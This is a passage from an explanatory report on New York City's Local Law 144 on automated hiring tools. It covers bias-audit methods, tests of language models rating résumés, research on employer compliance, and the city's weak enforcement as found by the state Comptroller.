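The median was an improvement on DCWP's first draft, which compared the groups' average scores. Filippi and colleagues found that comparing averages consistently understated disparities. They proposed calculating the impact ratio at every possible cutoff, then reporting either the average ratio or the share of cutoffs at which the ratio reaches 0.80. They acknowledged that if the employer's cutoff is known, measuring the disparity there is better. This needs no new statistics and would suit employers with a fixed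 cutoff. The problem extends beyond one company's data. *Auditing the Audits*, a study of published results, concludes that the audits rely on measures that do not represent how employers use the tools.

Even a ratio at the right cutoff covers only part of the hiring process. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino point out that a model's output shows who received a high ranking, but not who was offered the job or accepted it. Interviewers may widen or reverse a disparity after the software ranks the candidates.

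### Language models as recruiters

Employers can now ask a general-purpose language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to rate a résumé without training it on their own past hires. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) tried this with 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate each applicant from 1 to 5 based on the résumé and interview transcript.

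The impact ratios depended on which rating counted as a pass. When only a 5 counted, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants. When a 4 was enough, white applicants passed more often. When a 3 was enough, the groups passed at nearly the same rate. The estimates were imprecise, especially at the top rating. The researchers also could not tell from the ratios whether the model was biased or the groups differed in their qualifications.

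They therefore ran a second test, a correspondence experiment. They made eight copies of each application and changed only the names, pronouns and other signs of identity, so that the copies represented women and men of four racial or ethnic groups. Across eight models, women generally scored moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. An auditor who looked only at GPT-3.5's ratios with a pass mark of 4 would have suspected the opposite racial bias.

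This method also has limits. A model that isn't given names will pass even if it penalizes another detail, such as a college or hobby, that is more common in one group. Gaebler and colleagues also note that other researchers have found disparities in the opposite direction, so a result for one job and one set of applicants may not hold for others. The models they tested are now several generations old.

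Neither of their tests shows whether the ratings are any good. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman 2026) tested this with constructed résumés. Many of the models could not consistently choose the more qualified candidate's résumé. When two candidates were equally qualified, the models did not reliably decline to rank one above the other. They also chose some demographic groups more often than others, occasionally favoring historically marginalized ones. The required audit might detect the differences between groups, but not the failure to choose the more qualified candidate.

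### Should the audit test whether a tool works?

There is a good case for keeping the audit narrow. The auditor needs only each applicant's sex, race or ethnicity, and result, and the same arithmetic works for a video interview or a résumé scanner. Employers and their lawyers already know the method, because federal guidelines on employee selection have centered on disparate impact since 1978. A tool that picks applicants at random wastes the employer's money but does not discriminate. One can also argue that employers have their own reasons to avoid such useless software, whereas discrimination harms other people.

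Testing validity is much harder. An employer has to measure its hires' performance over time and compare it with their original scores. A tool that works for sales staff may not work for nurses, so each job may need its own study. Small employers will rarely have enough data. With 20 hires, chance alone would produce a correlation of at least 0.3, positive or negative, between scores and performance about one time in five. The employer also never learns how the rejected applicants would have performed. And if supervisors' ratings are biased, a tool can appear valid because it reproduces their bias.

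Some of these difficulties are also reasons not to leave the matter to employers. If employers never see how rejected applicants would have done, they may not notice that their software is worthless. Stoyanovich told DCWP that employers who buy tools that don't work miss well-qualified people because of "a self-fulfilling prophecy delivered by a tool". Job seekers also have their own interest in not losing a job for arbitrary reasons, even if the software is equally arbitrary toward everyone.

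An audit could test more than impact ratios without requiring a full validation study. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should at least be able to choose a system's inputs and observe its outputs. This access does not expose the vendor's code or training data, and it lets an auditor use one standard procedure to test many products, even before an employer adopts them. DCWP's rules do not specify what access an auditor must have, and an auditor can calculate the required ratios entirely from records of past results.

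For the center's stability audit, subscriptions to both products cost about $3,000, not including the researchers' labor. The team published its software for others to use. A uniform stability test would keep much of the simplicity that makes the impact ratio attractive, and it would have detected Crystal's problem with PDFs.

It would not catch every useless tool. Software that assigned each applicant a random number and stored it would be perfectly stable and would usually have good impact ratios in large groups. Castleman's method could detect such a tool, because random scores would favor the stronger of two résumés only half the time. That test comes close to answering Stoyanovich's question about the coin flip, but it measures whether software can identify the better résumé, and the person with the better résumé may not be the better employee.

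## Do employers comply, and does the city enforce the law?

Few employers have published a bias audit under Local Law 144, but outsiders cannot tell how many should have. DCWP has relied on complaints to find violations and has received few. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, called this enforcement system ineffective. As of early December 2026, no fine under the law is publicly known.

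Three outside research teams, none of them from R/AI, have studied compliance. Stoyanovich's testimony on the law predates enforcement. Some of the researchers were not neutral. Staff of Data & Society worked on two of the studies and staff of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) on the third. Data & Society and the ACLU's New York affiliate had both asked DCWP for stricter rules.

### 391 employers and 18 audits

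For *Null Compliance*, researchers at Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports had 155 students look for audits and notices as a job seeker might. Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, about four months after enforcement began, the students searched the websites, LinkedIn pages and Indeed pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the results and asked employers for corrections.

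The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (5%) had posted an audit and 12 (4%) a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had posted both in a form that complied with the law as the researchers understood it.

The sample does not represent the city's employers. The team drew it at random from a list of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, ran leading internship programs or had turned up in a pilot search for audits. Including the pilot companies probably raised the share with an audit. But the students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

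Some employers published the documents in places where few people would look, such as a website's footer or FAQ page. Students who failed to find an audit clicked through 19 pages on average. Only 31% of the documents that students flagged as possible audits were audits. The others included privacy notices, diversity reports and financial audits.

A missing audit does not prove a violation. *Null Compliance* lists seven possible explanations, and its title refers to this uncertainty. The table adds what each would mean under the law.

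| Why a search might find nothing | Is it a violation? |
|---|---|
| The employer does not use an AEDT | No |
| The employer has decided that its software is not an AEDT | Only if the employer is wrong |
| The employer uses an AEDT but has not heard of the law | Yes |
| The employer is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| The employer has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if it is using the tool |
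| The employer sends its notice by email or post | No, but the audit summary must still be online |
| The employer has posted the documents somewhere obscure | Possibly |

Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider can't check such a claim, because it depends on how much weight the employer gives the software's output. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that an employer may say it gives other factors equal weight while its hiring managers pay most attention to the AI's output, and that it is unclear how anyone would find out.

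The number of published audits is also an imperfect measure of how many employers the law covers. One employer posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not an AEDT. Another told the researchers that it used AEDTs elsewhere but avoided using them for jobs in New York City in order to comply. The law may therefore have changed that employer's behavior without producing an audit.

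### Audits that employers keep private

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Several auditors described clients that had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it.

Employers have a financial reason to avoid publishing an audit. Publishing an impact ratio below four fifths gives federal regulators and rejected applicants possible evidence of discrimination, and an employer that never commissions an audit avoids creating that evidence. Its lawyers may conclude that a city fine is a smaller risk than a federal lawsuit.

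The published results fit this explanation. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in *Null Compliance* were below 0.8, yet auditors said in the interviews that many, if not most, tools on the market would fall below that level for some group. The researchers also learned that one employer had removed an audit with two ratios below 0.8 from its website before their search began. The employer did not answer their questions and may simply have stopped using the tool.

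This suggests selective publication but does not show how common it is. The auditors spoke from experience with their own clients, and many also sell advice on fixing biased tools.

Groves and colleagues also heard about problems that arose before audits were published. Vendors were often reluctant to release data, and confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers made it harder to obtain. One auditor said DCWP's guidance on choosing data was so loose that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows that gave excellent results. Some auditors were still guessing applicants' race or sex from their names, which the rules forbid. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women because women make up about half the population.

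The interviewees also saw some benefits. One auditor said clients were documenting their systems and talking about responsible AI for the first time. Another compared the law to the first pancake, which is always bad but makes the later ones possible. Groves and colleagues, however, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of auditing.

### What the published audits contain

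*Auditing the Audits* (2025) covers a longer period, from July 2023 to early November 2024. Marissa Gerchick and colleagues at the ACLU and three universities collected every audit they could find. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports, which contained 116 audits of particular tools and positions. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit in the collection.

In the later study, 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios involved race or ethnicity, alone or combined with sex. The 53% can't be compared directly with the earlier study's nine low ratios out of 386, because it counts audits rather than ratios. Those nine ratios could have come from as many as nine of the earlier study's 13 unique reports.

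Many employers do not know the race or sex of some applicants, and 83% of the audits left people out for this reason. The rules allow this if the audit summary gives the number of people left out. But leaving people out can change the result. Suppose 200 of 400 men and 100 of 200 women advance, so both groups have a rate of 50% and a ratio of 1.00. The tool has also evaluated 100 people whose sex is unknown. If all 100 are women and none advanced, the women's true rate is 100 out of 300, or 33%, and their ratio is 0.67. If all 100 advanced instead, the women's rate is 67%, and the men's ratio falls to 0.75.

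Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of calculation for every audit that gave the number of missing people. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledged that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they instead divided the missing people among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits had little connection to real hiring. At least one auditor used a random number generator to invent applicants' scores. Such an audit will usually produce good results however the tool treats real applicants. In another audit, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

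Other problems would be easy for a regulator to spot. In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although employers must publish it. More than half of the audits reported a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rules require. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have stopped using the tool or broken the rule that an audit must be less than a year old.

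Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on HireVue's tools contained many identical figures. DCI Consulting produced all the reports. The rules allow employers to pool their data, so the overlap may be legal, but readers can't tell how much of the data in a report came from the employer that published it.

### The Comptroller's audit of DCWP

The Comptroller's office examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits under Local Law 144, and DLA Piper, a law firm that sells advice on complying with it, have described the findings. Both firms benefit if employers expect stricter enforcement, but their accounts of the main findings agree.

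State auditors called 311, the city's information and complaint line, and tried to report violations. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of these calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for DCI, reports that operators often sent callers to other agencies. One operator told a caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The city did not record most of the calls as complaints about AEDTs.

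The state Comptroller's office also checked DCWP's work on 32 companies that had published audits. DCWP had found one problem. The Comptroller's office found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. A single company may account for several of them.

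DCWP took the names of the 32 companies from work by Cornell and the ACLU, the institutions behind two of the compliance studies. The researchers knew about these companies because the companies had published something, so DCWP could find defective audits but not employers that used an AEDT and published nothing.

DCWP had a formal workbook for investigations and could ask the city's Office of Technology and Innovation for technical help, but DLA Piper reports that DCWP used neither when it decided whether the companies had complied. The Comptroller also found that DCWP did not routinely check whether employers renewed their audits each year. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller described enforcement actions as rare and poorly documented, and found that DCWP had not checked whether employers fixed the problems. Timko and Schmidt do not describe any particular action or mention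 any fines.

### Why so few people complain

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection invites people, on its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, to report an employer that "used an AEDT" without meeting the law's requirements. But a candidate usually learns about the tool from the employer's notice. If the employer breaks the law by not sending one, the candidate may not know there is a violation to report.

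Suppose two employers use the same résumé scoring software. One posts an audit that is 14 months old, so anyone who reads the date can see that it has expired. The other has never had an audit and tells nobody about the software, and its applicants receive an ordinary rejection email. The second employer has done more to break the law but is less likely to face a complaint.

Even a candidate who suspects that an employer used software does not know how the employer weighed its output, and so cannot tell whether the law applied. One expert told Groves and colleagues that job seekers who complain to DCWP face an impossible burden of proof. They also have little to gain from complaining, because the law gives them no right to sue over a violation.

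A low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers are complying, because the city would receive few complaints whether violations were rare or were common but hidden.

*Null Compliance* states that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement, but that DCWP rarely used it. DCWP's review of the 32 companies supports the Comptroller at least in part, because the agency needed no complaint to read audits that employers had posted online.

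A public register of audits would make some violations easier to find. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register a compliant audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool. DCWP could then see when an audit expired, and employers could not quietly replace an old one. But a register would not reveal an employer that wrongly believes, or pretends, that its software is not an AEDT. For that reason, *Null Compliance* recommends covering any system that scores or ranks job seekers, regardless of how the employer says it uses the output.

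### DCWP's defense

Six months before the Comptroller published the findings, DCWP's commissioner at the time told the City Council that the agency was "not a subject matter expert" in artificial intelligence or discrimination (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The law took shape in the final weeks of the de Blasio administration, which had given DCWP no new resources to make up for its lack of expertise. Mayuga said DCWP had not received a significant number of complaints and took an "education-first approach". The agency had talked with auditors, businesses and civil rights groups, and had sent information to community organizations and other city bodies.

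The lack of money is a reasonable defense, because the Council gave a consumer and labor agency responsibility for a new kind of statistical audit, and investigating how employers make decisions takes time. The lack of expertise is a weaker excuse, since DCWP had consulted the Office of Technology and Innovation when it wrote the rules but did not ask for its help when reviewing the 32 companies. The Comptroller also disputed the claim about education and found that DCWP had done little outreach on the law.

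DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, and that limited resources were the reason it relied mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and part of another. Timko and Schmidt report that the agency promised to:

- explain more clearly how to file a complaint, train its staff and track each complaint from start to finish;
- consult the technology office and review audits more thoroughly;
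- monitor whether employers have their tools audited every year;
- make more use of interviews, demonstrations of the tools and documents about how they work.

DCWP would not study why it received so few complaints or set up a process for finding violations without them. It also declined to investigate every potential violation the Comptroller had identified, though it said it might look at some.

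These refusals weaken the agency's main argument. DCWP could have tested its belief that violations are uncommon by investigating the 17 potential ones or by finding out why people do not complain. The improvements it accepted should help candidates who already know that an employer used a tool, but will do much less for those who do not.

### Enforcement under Sam Levine

DCWP gave that reply under its previous leadership. Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission during the Biden administration, took over as commissioner in early 2026, after the election of Mayor Zohran Mamdani. In April, *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), from the law firm Gibson Dunn, advised companies to reassess how they comply with the city's rules.

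According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), Mamdani has increased the agency's budget and staff, and a new Research and Analytics Division can support complex investigations that depend on data. WilmerHale, which defends companies in such investigations, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their AEDTs.

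DCWP's known successes under Levine involve other laws. The new division helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for food delivery workers, as Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* reports. In July 2026, Walgreens and three other companies agreed to pay more than $2.3 million over work schedules and paid time off, according to Law360's *NYC Hits Walgreens, 3 Others With $2.3M In Worker Pay Fines*. These cases show that the agency will pursue large employers. But workers generally know when they are missing pay or time off, while a rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved.

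The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine said the city should regulate AI partly by enforcing its existing laws, in a speech shortly before an October City Council hearing on AI. Local Law 144 would be an obvious place to start, but there is no publicly known case under it from his first ten months and no confirmed change to the law or its rules.

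Others still discussed the law mainly in terms of its origins or its past failures. In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal group that favors free markets, reviewed recent developments in regulating AI in employment. Its entry for New York City was the Comptroller's audit from the previous December. On September 15, the New York City Public Advocate, an elected watchdog over city government, published *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), a report calling for more safeguards on AI. Its introduction presents Local Law 144 as the first law of its kind in the country, and as an example of how cities and states are regulating AI without a comprehensive national law.
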